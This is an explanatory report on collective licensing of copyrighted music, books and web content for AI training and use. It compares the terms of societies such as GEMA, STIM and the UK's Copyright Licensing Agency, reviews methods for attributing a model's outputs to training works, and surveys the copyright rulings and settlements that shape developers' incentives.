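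GEMA's fee applies to any provider active in the German market, wherever it trained the model. GEMA argues that training data remains in the finished model, so generating music in Germany uses its members' works again. According to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026), GEMA has also sued OpenAI and the AI music company Suno and won both cases in Munich, but neither judgment is final.

The second charge covers the later use of AI-generated music, for example on streaming platforms or as background music. GEMA wants rightsholders to receive at least as much from this use as they would from music written entirely by people. A café owner who replaced her usual recordings with AI songs would then save nothing on her GEMA licence. This pricing rule might affect behaviour because it removes one reason to switch.

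The rest of GEMA's published model concerns payment. It does not require a new licence for retraining, and it lists no forbidden uses. No AI company is publicly known to have taken the licence.

### Training on books and articles

The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency offers a licence for training, fine-tuning and retrieval, and says it will tailor the permissions to the uses a developer asks for. In *AI Training Licensing for Businesses*, the agency also promises an indemnity, which would cover the developer against infringement claims by third parties. For instance, an author might claim that her publisher had no right to license her book for AI. The indemnity makes the licence more attractive, but the agency cannot easily measure the risk it takes on while so many contracts do not mention training.

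Publishers have to opt in. They choose which works to include and whether to allow training, fine-tuning, retrieval or some combination, according to *AI and Publishing*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. A medical publisher could refuse to allow training on its current textbooks but let a chatbot consult them, which would leave the publisher in control of later editions. The chosen works go into a repository from which developers can license them, so a developer that gets its files there won't receive the excluded works.

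According to Wiggin, the money under this scheme goes back to publishers. Authors can be paid separately through ALCS, the writers' society, which helped to develop the licence. Rijo reports that the University of Amsterdam paper on AI licensing examines levies and residual rights as other ways to pay authors.

The British licence has taken longer than planned. The agency first announced it for the third quarter of 2025, and in its current description it still invites developers to enquire and rightsholders to find out more. According to Wiggin, publishers first opt in, and then the societies and AI developers will "implement the licensing framework" together. The agency has not published a price or named any developer that has signed.

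In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center's annual licence for businesses lets a customer train AI applications, summarise documents and mine text, but only for internal use, according to a speaker's profile published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. A drug company could train a model on licensed journal articles for its own chemists, but it could not sell the model to hospitals under that licence.

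The newer AI Systems Training License covers models for use outside the organisation that trains them. The Copyright Clearance Center's *Addressing Responsible AI with Voluntary Collective Licensing* presents it as a lawful alternative to training without permission. The licence is voluntary and, like the center's other mandates, non-exclusive. The center's descriptions do not mention retraining, attribution or limits on what the finished model may do. Licensing internal and external use separately does limit deployment, but its main effect is to put a separate price on external use, the more valuable permission.

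Licensing for training is less advanced in Australia. In May 2026 the Copyright Agency was still asking members whether to license their works for retrieval and for developing models (*Collective licensing for AI*, 2026). It was also discussing with schools and governments which AI activities their statutory licences already allow.

### Prompts at work

The strictest published terms apply to office workers. Since May 2025, new and renewed business licences from the UK's Copyright Licensing Agency have let staff put extracts from participating publishers' works into prompts. The price depends on the business's industry and its number of professional employees. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025), another law firm's summary, sets out the conditions.

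An employee may use up to 5% of a publication or one chapter or article, whichever is greater. She could use a whole 30-page chapter of a 400-page book, for example, even though it exceeds 5%. Neither her prompt nor the answer may be used to train or fine-tune a model, so her employer must use a tool that does not train on them or turn that function off.

The licence also restricts what the company does with the answers:

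- It cannot build them into its products or use them to compete with published works.
- It cannot store them systematically in a database or library.
- If it shares an answer outside the company, it must cite the source and leave out any substantial part of the original.
- It must not pretend that a person wrote the text.

A press officer may therefore use an AI summary while drafting her own company's news release, but an agency may not do the same for a client. Posting an AI-generated answer on social media would probably break the terms, because most platforms train their own models on what users post. The Copyright Licensing Agency can inspect a licensee's records and systems up to twice a year to check compliance.

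These conditions bind the company that buys the licence, not the AI developer, but they may influence developers indirectly. A developer that wants to sell to thousands of licensed companies has a commercial reason to offer a setting that keeps prompts out of training, even if it has no agreement with a society.

Australia's Copyright Agency made a similar change for news content in May 2025, and planned to add journal articles and other works in mid-2026 if members authorised it. In 2026 the British and Australian societies agreed to include each other's works in their workplace licences. The Copyright Licensing Agency (2026) calls this the first AI agreement between two members of IFRRO, the federation of reprographic societies. Staff in a London office can now use an Australian author's article in a prompt under conditions that the British society negotiated.

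### Websites and the RSL Collective

Most of the text that developers copy comes from websites whose owners belong to no collecting society. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard for these sites, launched in September 2025 with support from companies including Reddit, Yahoo and Medium. A site puts its terms in a file that can be read by crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. The owner can allow free use, require credit, or ask for a subscription, a fee for each crawl, or a fee each time a model uses the site's content in an answer.

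The RSL Collective is a non-profit that negotiates for the sites that join, and its founders compare it to ASCAP. Its launch attracted publishers, but no large AI developer joined as a customer. The RSL file cannot technically stop a crawler that ignores it, so sites also need blocking tools or a legal claim. On a forum, the operator chooses the terms, so Reddit, for example, can set conditions for AI companies without asking the people who wrote the posts.

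### The terms side by side

| Licence | Uses covered | Opt-in? | Price basis | Reporting duties | Limits on the model or its output | Known licensees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIM | Training and generated music | Yes | Fees, revenue share and an upfront sum | Attribution results for outputs | New licence for retraining; labelling; no large advertising, broadcast or film use without a further deal | Songfox |
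| GEMA | Training, generated music and its later use | Not stated | 30% of net income, with a minimum tied to output | Not stated | None stated | None |
| Copyright Licensing Agency, training | Training, fine-tuning, retrieval | Yes | Not published | Not stated | Publishers choose the permitted purposes | None |
| Copyright Licensing Agency, workplace | Prompts | Participating publishers | Staff numbers and industry | Up to two audits a year | No training on prompts; limits on use of answers | Businesses and public bodies |
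| Copyright Clearance Center, AI Systems Training License | Training for external use | Yes | Not published | Not stated | None stated | None |
| Copyright Agency, workplace | Prompts | Members authorise works other than news | Annual business licence | Not stated | Workplace tools only | Businesses |
| RSL | Crawling, training, answers | Yes, by the site | Set by the site | Depends on the terms | Site chooses the permitted uses | None at launch |

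### Who has signed and what they have paid

GEMA says it introduced the world's first licensing model for generative AI, STIM says it signed the first collective AI licence, and the Copyright Licensing Agency advertises the first voluntary collective licence for AI training. SACD, a French society that represents authors for stage and screen, may have signed a licence before any of them. According to SAA, a federation of European audiovisual authors' societies, SACD licensed an AI scriptwriting company called Genario in 2024 for a percentage of the company's revenue. SAA knew of no other such licence for film and television at the time.

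Songfox and Genario are both small, specialised companies. CISAC's announcement says STIM launched its licence with two startups, but it names only Songfox as a licensee. The other startup it mentions, Sureel, supplies the attribution. STIM says any AI company that meets its criteria can have the licence. No developer of a large general-purpose model is known to have accepted a training licence from any of these societies.

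European governments reported much the same in response to a questionnaire the Council of the European Union sent them in January 2025. Collecting societies rarely licensed works for AI training, and most respondents said developers were unwilling to negotiate, according to MLex, a legal news service that saw a summary of the responses. Many governments relied on collecting societies for their answers, so the responses may omit the developers' view.

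Developers have been much more willing to deal with large companies. Schwarzkopp reports that by December 2026 the major record companies and some slightly smaller ones had licences with several AI firms. In September, Universal Music agreed a multi-year partnership with ElevenLabs, an American company known for synthetic speech (Nehrkorn, 2026, *ElevenLabs schließt erste Lizenzvereinbarung mit einem Majorlabel*). Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency told the UK Parliament that direct deals for text also tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers or media companies. She was promoting a licence for everyone else, but Open Future, which does not sell licences, makes the same observation.

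If the law requires a licence at all, a developer that licenses recordings from a label also needs rights in the compositions, which collecting societies may be able to license. Some labels, though, belong to groups that also own music publishers, and those groups may be able to offer both.

There are no public figures for what Songfox has paid STIM or what any songwriter has received from it. SAA did not give the percentage that Genario pays. The workplace licences probably bring in more, since they extend existing contracts with many businesses, but the societies have not published how much of that income comes from AI. So it is too early to judge the training licences by their payouts, but their low uptake shows that a society can write demanding conditions without yet having much power to impose them.

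### Charging for what the law may already allow

Some of the societies' licences may cover uses that don't require permission. Viveca Still, an adviser at Finland's finance ministry and an editor of the Nordic legal journal *Lov & Data*, raises this problem in *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026). She examines whether Nordic societies' AI licences comply with the EU's copyright directive and its directive on collecting societies.

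Still accepts that the text and data mining exceptions have uncertain limits, especially for generative AI. But she considers it clear that a company needs permission to include protected works in an AI system's output, and does not need it for a use that an exception plainly covers. If a society sells one licence for both kinds of use, the customer may be paying for something it could do for free. The directive on collecting societies requires them to negotiate in good faith, and Still asks whether they can do so while extending licences to uses that need no permission.

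The Nordic music societies had already taken a much broader view. Their joint *Position on licensing of generative AI* states that developing and selling any AI model or service involves acts that require a licence, including collecting data, splitting it into tokens and building datasets. It also mentions text and data mining, "if and to the extent it applies". STIM has separately reserved its members' rights against mining. Its *Reservation for text and data mining for use in artificial intelligence* covers language models and music generators, as well as recommendation algorithms and the gathering of statistics.

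Such reservations are the societies' best answer to Still, because a commercial developer does need a licence where they are valid. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that many Danish rightsholders have opted out, partly on the advice of the music society Koda and the publishers' association, and can then license mining individually or collectively.

This answer does not cover every case. Rightsholders cannot opt out of the EU's separate exception for scientific research by universities, libraries and similar institutions. Some reservations may also be invalid, for example because a crawler could not read them. A society that charges for a licence in these cases might still collect money, particularly from small companies without a copyright lawyer. But it would gain little influence, because a licensee that discovered it did not need the licence could stop paying and ignore the conditions.

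In June 2026, Norway's music society, TONO, told parliament that a broad exception with an opt-out does not work (*Input to the bill on amendments to the Intellectual Property Act*, 2026). That may be a good reason to change the law, but Still's question is whether the societies follow the law as it stands.

The EU's Court of Justice may not soon settle whether the text and data mining exception covers AI training. In his opinion of November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar accepts that training a language model involves copying works, but he thinks applying the exception to it would not unreasonably harm rightsholders. He also considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the Hungarian publisher's articles. If the judges agree that these questions are hypothetical, they could decide the case without ruling on training.

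### Who approved the conditions

Some of the licence terms go beyond payment. STIM's rules on retraining and onward use, the British publishers' choice of purposes and the workplace ban on training affect when a company can train, what it may train on or what happens to the results. None of the published terms bars military or surveillance uses, gives contributors a say before a developer releases a model's weights, or requires a developer to retire a model after a breach.

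Ordinary members seem to have had little part in writing these conditions. In Britain, the publishers' society (PLS) and the writers' society (ALCS) agreed in April 2025 that the Copyright Licensing Agency should develop the training licence, according to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025). Four publishing trade associations own and direct PLS, while writers own ALCS. PLS then surveyed publishers that license their works through the agency, asking whether they would consider opting in and what worried them, according to the PPA, a British publishers' association. The survey let publishers comment on the licence but not vote on it. Writers who were not publishers could not take part and had to rely on ALCS.

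At GEMA, the supervisory board sets tariffs, so the 30% rate would normally need its approval rather than the assembly's. Most GEMA members are associates, who have no direct vote in choosing the board.

In its announcement, STIM credits its managers with the licence and does not mention a members' vote. Songwriters can choose whether to opt in, but only to the terms as a whole. A songwriter who would welcome a tool for making covers, but never wants her work to help produce an advertisement, cannot add that condition herself. She has to either stay out or trust STIM to turn advertisers down.

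## Measuring what each work contributes to a model

Somebody can log each song a radio station plays, but there is no similar record of a song's influence on a model, because every work in the training data adjusts the same weights and no part of the finished model comes from one song alone. Measuring a song's influence on an output means working out how the output would have differed if the developer had never used the song. Usually nobody has trained a model without that song, so its influence has to be estimated.

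### STIM's two rules

STIM's AI licence brings in money for training and money from the music that models generate, and STIM divides the two differently. Training money is split equally among all the works in the licence, so STIM needs only a list of works to divide it. If a developer paid €100,000 to train on 5,000 works, each would earn €20, whatever its length.

Money from generated music goes to the works that influenced each output, as determined by attribution. Where attribution is not reliable enough, STIM pays by analogy, based on how the service used the works in its training data. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested". For now, licensees must submit their analyses every month, partly so that STIM can evaluate the technology.

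STIM's public explanation gives no threshold for reliability, though many payments could depend on that threshold. A songwriter whose unusual style is popular with users would benefit from accurate attribution, but the fallback might pay her no more than anyone else.

### Training again without the work

The most direct way to measure a song's influence is leave-one-out retraining. A researcher uses a model to generate a piece of music and records how likely the model was to produce it. She then removes one song from the training data, trains a second model in the same way, and checks how likely that model is to produce the same piece. The difference between the two likelihoods is the song's score. To score another song, she puts the first one back, removes the other, and trains again.

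Retraining a model to score each work quickly adds up to a lot of computing time. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026), retraining the smallest music model took just under an hour on one graphics processor. At that rate, scoring each of the 10,000 tracks would take about 9,000 hours, or just over a year, even though this only involved fine-tuning a model that others had already trained. The results can also vary between runs, because training involves chance and one track has little effect.

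Leave-one-out scores have another weakness, which more computing power would not fix. If two songs are nearly identical, removing either one changes little because the model can learn the same things from the other. Both songs then score close to zero, even if the model depends heavily on having one of them.

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes a legal test under which an output infringes a work if the model could not have generated that output without the work. Liang and Lu prove that when very unusual works are sufficiently rare, the share of outputs that depend on any single work shrinks towards zero as the training collection grows. If very unusual works keep appearing, some dependence can last. A right based on this test might therefore protect a few highly original composers and give the rest almost nothing, even though a developer could not have built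 the model without works like theirs.

### Estimates that avoid retraining

Influence functions estimate the results of retraining. They use gradients, which are lists of numbers that training software uses to adjust a model's weights. A researcher compares the gradient for a training song with the gradient for the generated piece. If the two point in similar directions, training on the song probably made the model more likely to generate the piece.

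If a model had only two weights and the gradient for the generated piece were (3, 1), a song with the gradient (2, 1) would score 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. A song with the gradient (−1, 2) would score 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, which would suggest that it made the piece slightly less likely.

A full influence function also corrects for how the weights interact, using a table with one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 420 million weights, the table would have about 176 quadrillion entries. Practical methods compress the gradients and approximate the table, which introduces further error.

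Embedding similarity is simpler and does not involve the model. Separate software turns each recording into a list of numbers describing how it sounds, and ranks the training songs by how close they are to the generated piece. A society could do this without the developer's cooperation if it knew which songs to compare. But resemblance is different from influence. Two songs may sound alike because both use a common chord progression, and a model may have learned about rhythm from recordings that sound nothing like its output.

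### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns together. His rule pays each member the average amount they add by joining, taken over every order in which the members could have joined. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of how this rule could set royalties for generative models. It measures the value of a group of works by how likely a model trained on them is to generate a given output, compared with a model trained only on public-domain material.

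For *n* owners, the Shapley value of owner *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group *S* without owner *i*, including the empty group. |S| is the number of owners in the group, v(S) is the value of a model trained on their works, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before owner *i*, and the second is the value her works add when she joins them.

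Suppose three songwriters, A, B and C, each own a catalogue. A model trained only on A's songs is worth 6, as is one trained only on B's, while one trained only on C's is worth 2. A model trained on A's and B's songs is worth only 7, because their songs are very similar. A model trained on A's and C's songs is worth 8, as is one trained on B's and C's, and one trained on all three catalogues is worth 9.

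| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The formula gives the same result. For A, it is ⅓ × 6 + ⅙ × 1 + ⅙ × 6 + ⅓ × 1 = 3.5.

Leave-one-out scores would be very different. Removing either A or B alone lowers the value by 1, from 9 to 8, and removing C alone lowers it by 2. But removing A and B together lowers it by 7, because only C's catalogue remains. If the songwriters had €9,000 to divide, Shapley values would give A and B €3,500 each and C €2,000. Dividing it in proportion to leave-one-out scores would give A and B €2,250 each and C €4,500.

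Shapley's rule is the only one that distributes the whole value, gives equal contributors equal amounts, gives nothing to a contributor who never adds anything, and produces values that add up across outputs. Wang and colleagues propose a royalty that differs slightly from this rule because it sets negative values to zero before calculating shares.

They tested the idea on image models fine-tuned on different combinations of four painters' works. The painter whose style an image resembled generally got the largest share. In a test on text, when the text was a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts got the highest value and proceedings of the European Parliament got a negative value.

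When Wang and colleagues asked for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not among the four brands whose owners were to be paid, the four owners' shares came out almost equal. They consider this sensible, since none of the four had a special claim. However, because the formula always divides the whole sum, the four companies would earn royalties even on a logo to which none of them had contributed much.

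The number of combinations is a bigger obstacle. Training a model for every combination of four owners takes 15 models. For 20 owners it takes more than a million, and STIM has over 100,000 members. Sampling and other shortcuts reduce the work, but Wang and colleagues expect their system to suit a handful of large owners. They warn that shares for very small sources would be tiny and possibly noisy. A society could count as one large owner, but it would still have to divide its share among its members.

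Owners might also cheat by copying their own works. If two catalogues are interchangeable and the model is worth 6 with either or both, each owner gets 3. If one owner registers a copy of her catalogue under another name, there are three interchangeable catalogues worth 2 each. She then collects 4, and the other owner gets 2.

Wang and colleagues also suggest using Shapley values to divide revenue between owners and the developer, without whom there would be no model. In the example with A, B and C, the developer would get 5.33 of the 9 and the three songwriters would share 3.67. If the songwriters formed one society that licensed everything or nothing, the society and the developer would each get 4.50.

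### How accurate the estimates are

To check an attribution method, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. In earlier work, the Swedish group behind *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* used a piano-music model that other researchers had retrained on random parts of its data (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026, in *ARIA*). This let the group compare predicted effects with real ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, four gradient-based methods scored between 0.089 and 0.318. On a larger audio model, where retraining was impractical, some methods ranked the training tracks in almost the same order for every output.

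In the group's November paper, Han and colleagues examined this last problem more closely by fine-tuning four music models on 30,000 ten-second segments and scoring every segment against 480 generated pieces. With every method, some segments scored highly whatever the model had generated. This tendency accounted for 1.4% to 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the method and model, compared with about 0.2% expected by chance. If royalties were based on these scores, part of every payment would go to the same few works.

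They separated each score into influence on the whole model, on a group of similar outputs, and on one output. The first part might justify a payment for training, and the last might justify a royalty on one song. But the last part depended on how they grouped the outputs. When they grouped them by patterns in the scores instead of by genre, 20% to 57% of the top 50 segments for a typical output changed. The choice of grouping, which few songwriters would notice, could therefore decide who gets paid.

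The scores did contain information. When Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 highest-scoring segments and retrained the model, the relevant outputs became less likely than when they removed 3,000 at random. Sag's claim that nobody can trace which works shaped an answer looks too strong for large groups of works, but close to right for a single song.

Embedding similarity has problems too. *TrueMuse* (Yu and Liu, 2026) created cases with known sources by fine-tuning 648 music models on small sets of clips, then tried to find those clips among 228,000 unrelated ones. When the sources were three clips by one musician, the ten closest matches included 30.5% of them on average. For clips representing a genre, the figure was 10.1%. Both results are far better than guessing, but they would be a poor basis for paying people. Accuracy also fell when the models learned from six clips instead of three,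 and a commercial model may learn from millions.

Some companies avoid the problem by recording what goes into each request. In a system built by the Seoul company Neutune, the user chooses registered recordings as references, and the software logs them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, argue that influence scores are not yet reliable enough for royalties and recommend these logs instead. Nearly all of them work for Neutune, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Their method makes uses countable again, as plays are, but it credits only the recordings a user selected. The works used to train the model would need a separate payment.

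Kim and colleagues also searched 994 generated instrumental parts for copies of training music. Listeners confirmed 32 reproductions among the parts the software had flagged. Neutune's own software found 29 of these, while CLAP, a widely used general-purpose similarity tool, found one. The listeners were co-authors of the paper. Because 31 of the 32 cases involved recordings registered twice, the comparison provides little evidence about other kinds of copying.

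A society could also account for the uncertainty when it pays. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Ma, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment rule that depends on both the score and how informative it is. The paper traces influence to whole catalogues rather than individual songs. It also finds that when several platforms compete, a platform gains from improving its attribution only once its measure becomes the most precise in the market. Most developers might therefore have little commercial reason to pay for better measurement.

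### Norway's experiment

The influence of a large group of works is much easier to measure. In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers asked their government for compensation if developers used their books to train language models. *The Mimir Project Technical Report* (2025), by the National Library of Norway, says the government wanted evidence for the negotiations and told the library to find out what copyrighted text contributes.

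The library prepared one dataset with copyrighted material and one without it. Researchers at two universities helped decide which models to train and how to test them, according to *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content*, published by NTNU, one of the two universities. Comparing models trained on the two datasets is a form of leave-one-out retraining that removes whole categories of text, so it needs only a few models.

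In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), books and newspapers tended to improve performance on a varied set of Norwegian tasks, but adding fiction seemed to reduce it. A scheme that paid strictly by measured contribution might therefore pay novelists nothing, even though the developer had copied their books too. The result also depends on the tasks, and fiction might have helped more on tests of storytelling.

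The researchers left the question of compensation to others. In December 2025 the National Library signed an agreement with Kopinor, Norway's reprographic society, acting for the country's media businesses. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright protected material* (2026) cites the experiment as establishing the "substantial value" of copyrighted training data. The library was the future licensee, so it had less reason than the publishers to exaggerate that value.

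According to Kopinor's *National Library*, the agreement lets developers of Norwegian and Sámi language models use newspaper content more than a year old, and rightsholders are paid. It also covers the licence under which the finished models must be released, which the National Library of Norway describes as an adapted open-source licence with some restrictions on use. The experiment helped rightsholders obtain an agreement even though it did not trace any output to a particular article. But it could not show how much to pay one newspaper or journalist, so the money has to be divided some other way.

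### Who controls the measure

STIM's preferred attribution provider, Sureel, uses its own method, which requires its software to be part of the training process. There the software learns what a Sureel patent calls "static attribution vectors" and uses them to help calculate each work's percentage influence. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that this method can't be used on models that developers trained without the software, such as those of the music companies Suno and Udio.

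In June 2026 Warner Music Group agreed to buy Sureel (Warner Music Group, 2026), which it said would remain a "standalone platform" serving the wider industry. In July Sureel and Symphonic Distribution, which serves independent artists and labels, announced a partnership. The Taiwanese technology site iThome reported that Sureel had long argued for independent third-party attribution (陳, 2026, *華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤*).

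Warner has a conflict of interest as Sureel's owner. It releases recordings and has a publishing arm with more than a million copyrights. It has also licensed music to Suno and Udio, as Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reports. When Warner's works share a pool of money with STIM members' works, a higher score for one side means less money for the other. In a pool of €1 million, raising the influence score of Warner's works from 20% to 22% would take €20,000 from everyone else.

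There is no evidence that Sureel has favoured Warner or intends to, but a songwriter could not tell if it did. She can check a radio station's playlist against a recording of the broadcast, but respectable attribution methods disagree by much more than two percentage points, so a change of that size would not reveal favouritism. Even an honest provider has to choose among these methods, and its owner might prefer one that happens to suit its own catalogue.

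A society could forbid its attribution provider to own music rights or shares in an AI developer, much as GEMA keeps most of its licensees off its supervisory board. STIM's terms mention Sureel only as an example, so STIM could approve a second provider. Having both providers analyze the same outputs would at least show members how much their results differ.

Independence would also require an audit by someone with access to the training files, the model and the provider's software. The auditor could fine-tune a small model on songs she chose, as Yu and Liu did, and see whether the provider identified them. She could also remove the highest-scoring songs and retrain. In the November study, this kind of check took about 830 hours of processor time, compared with 37 for the original fine-tuning, so an auditor would probably need to use a small copy of a commercial model. She should also choose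 which outputs to examine, since a developer that submits its own sample could leave out awkward cases.

Members would also need a say in any change of attribution method. ALCS members have to approve changes to the distribution rules, and a change of attribution method can move as much money. A songwriter who disputes her score would need to know which method produced it and how large the likely error is.

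### Whether a say requires attribution

A society can hold votes and set licence conditions without measuring how much each work contributes to a model. Members need to know whether a developer used their works, which records of the training data can show.

If the society tied votes to influence, whoever chose how to measure influence would settle the balance of power before the first vote. In the example with A, B and C, Shapley values would give A and B together 78% of the votes, while leave-one-out scores would give C half, enough for her to block any decision.

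Measurement could still strengthen members' position in negotiations. In the same example, a developer could easily do without A or B but not without both, which is useful to know when considering a joint withdrawal. This requires only a rough estimate for a large group, which is the most reliable kind of estimate.

It could also help a society enforce a condition that bans copied passages. The society would have to show only that an output reproduces a member's song, which people can check by listening, and not calculate how much the song contributed to the model.

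## What makes a developer agree to a licence

A developer that wants to train on a society's repertoire can buy a licence, use the works without one and risk a lawsuit, or leave them out. It has reason to pay no more than the profit the works would add or the loss it expects in court if it uses them without permission, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a society's songs would add €10 million to a developer's profits, and losing a lawsuit over them would cost €40 million. If the developer puts its chance of losing at 10%, its expected loss is €4 million, and it would pay up to that much for a licence. If a court ruling raises the chance to 50%, the expected loss becomes €20 million, but the developer would still pay no more than €10 million, because above that price it would do better without the songs. Conditions in the licence lower this maximum, so if a ban on surveillance would cost the developer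 €2 million in sales, the society could charge at most €8 million.

A collecting society that wants to impose conditions therefore needs works that are hard to replace and a law that makes unlicensed use expensive. As of December 2026, the law varies by country, and several of the most important cases are unresolved.

### Fair use in the United States

American law allows "fair use" of a work without permission or payment. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. If training is fair use, a developer does not need a society's permission to train on a work.

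In June 2025 two federal judges in California sided with developers on training, for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them. If higher courts agree, a developer may need only a second-hand copy of a book, not a licence. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had produced too little evidence of harm. He thought other authors might win by showing that a flood of AI-written books dilutes the market for human-written ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both rulings depend on the evidence in each case.

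The developer Ross Intelligence, which had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters' legal database Westlaw, lost on appeal in September 2026. Its contractors had written about 25,000 training memos, taking many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling that Ross's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use.

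Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, takes this to rule out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court's summary gives narrower grounds, namely that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross's software also only returned passages from existing judgments. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

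The next major ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing a dozen or more combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by authors, newspapers and others. In September the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial. Stein accepted 56 outside briefs in November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Sag and Samuelson, who both doubt that collective licensing for AI can work, joined briefs that support neither side.

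The US Justice Department has told Stein that training is fair use. It argued that compulsory paid licensing would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*) and called Chhabria's dilution theory "deeply flawed" (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). But the department separates training from a model's outputs (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*), so a developer could still be liable for an output that copies a song.

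Societies can influence the legal question by offering licences. In 1994 the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Stein, held that Texaco needed permission to photocopy journal articles for its scientists, partly because it could have bought a licence through the Copyright Clearance Center. Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' lobby, cites the case in its brief to Stein and argues that "robust" markets for AI training licences already exist. If he accepts this argument, the societies' licences will have helped establish that developers need permission, even though hardly any developer has bought one.

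Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument that a lost training fee counts as harm to the owner. The argument is circular, because an owner loses the fee only if the law entitles her to charge it, which is what the judge has to decide.

### Europe's opt-out and GEMA's lawsuits

The EU's text and data mining exception applies only to works that a developer can lawfully access. Owners who reserve their rights online have to do so in machine-readable form. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled against a photographer whose picture LAION, a non-profit that builds image datasets, had copied in 2021. The picture agency's website had a ban on automated copying, but it was written in ordinary language, and the court was not satisfied that software in 2021 could have read it.

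A society can help by writing valid reservations for all its members at once. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Recital 106, a passage explaining the act's purpose, extends this requirement to models trained elsewhere. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts these rules with the American government's position. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided whether the exception covers generative training.

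GEMA has not waited for that decision. In November 2025 it won a case against OpenAI in the Munich regional court over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model contained copies of the lyrics, and that the exception covers copying for analysis but not a lasting copy inside a model. OpenAI has appealed. Even if the ruling stands, a developer might respond by preventing memorisation and filtering outputs, which could cost less than 30% of its income.

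GEMA's case against Suno concerned six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", and Suno admitted using some of them during development, according to *KI-Urteil*. In July 2026 the same Munich court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs for training in the United States, by memorising them in its model, by offering that model in Germany, and through the songs it generated. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) summarises the judgment for a branch of the British journalists' union, whose members also want payment from AI companies.

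The Munich court spent about 30 pages applying American fair-use law to copying that took place in America. It found that Suno had got around YouTube's download restrictions and so had no lawful access to the songs. It disagreed on memorisation with an English court that had ruled against the picture agency Getty Images in its case against Stability AI. The Munich judges compared a model to an MP3 file, which holds a song even though compression discards some of the sound.

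Suno may no longer use the songs without permission, as n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) also reports. Suno must disclose its profits from them. The judgment is not final, and the court has yet to settle damages. A ban on six songs would barely inconvenience Suno, but if higher courts uphold the reasoning, GEMA could apply it to the rest of its repertoire. The Munich court also accepted that German law on collecting societies entitled GEMA to bring the case there. Individual songwriters would struggle to pay for such a lawsuit.

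### Anthropic's settlement with authors

Anthropic won the part of *Bartz* about training but still faced a trial over pirated books. Damages for the roughly 480,000 books in the case could have reached $72 billion at the US maximum of $150,000 a work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before legal costs. Mills gives July 2026 as the date of the settlement's final approval.

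The settlement had some features of a collecting society. Lawyers negotiated for a large group of authors and publishers, an administrator kept a list of eligible works, and for many books the default was to split the payment equally between author and publisher. The settlement covered only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and had been registered for American copyright in time, so many authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded received nothing.

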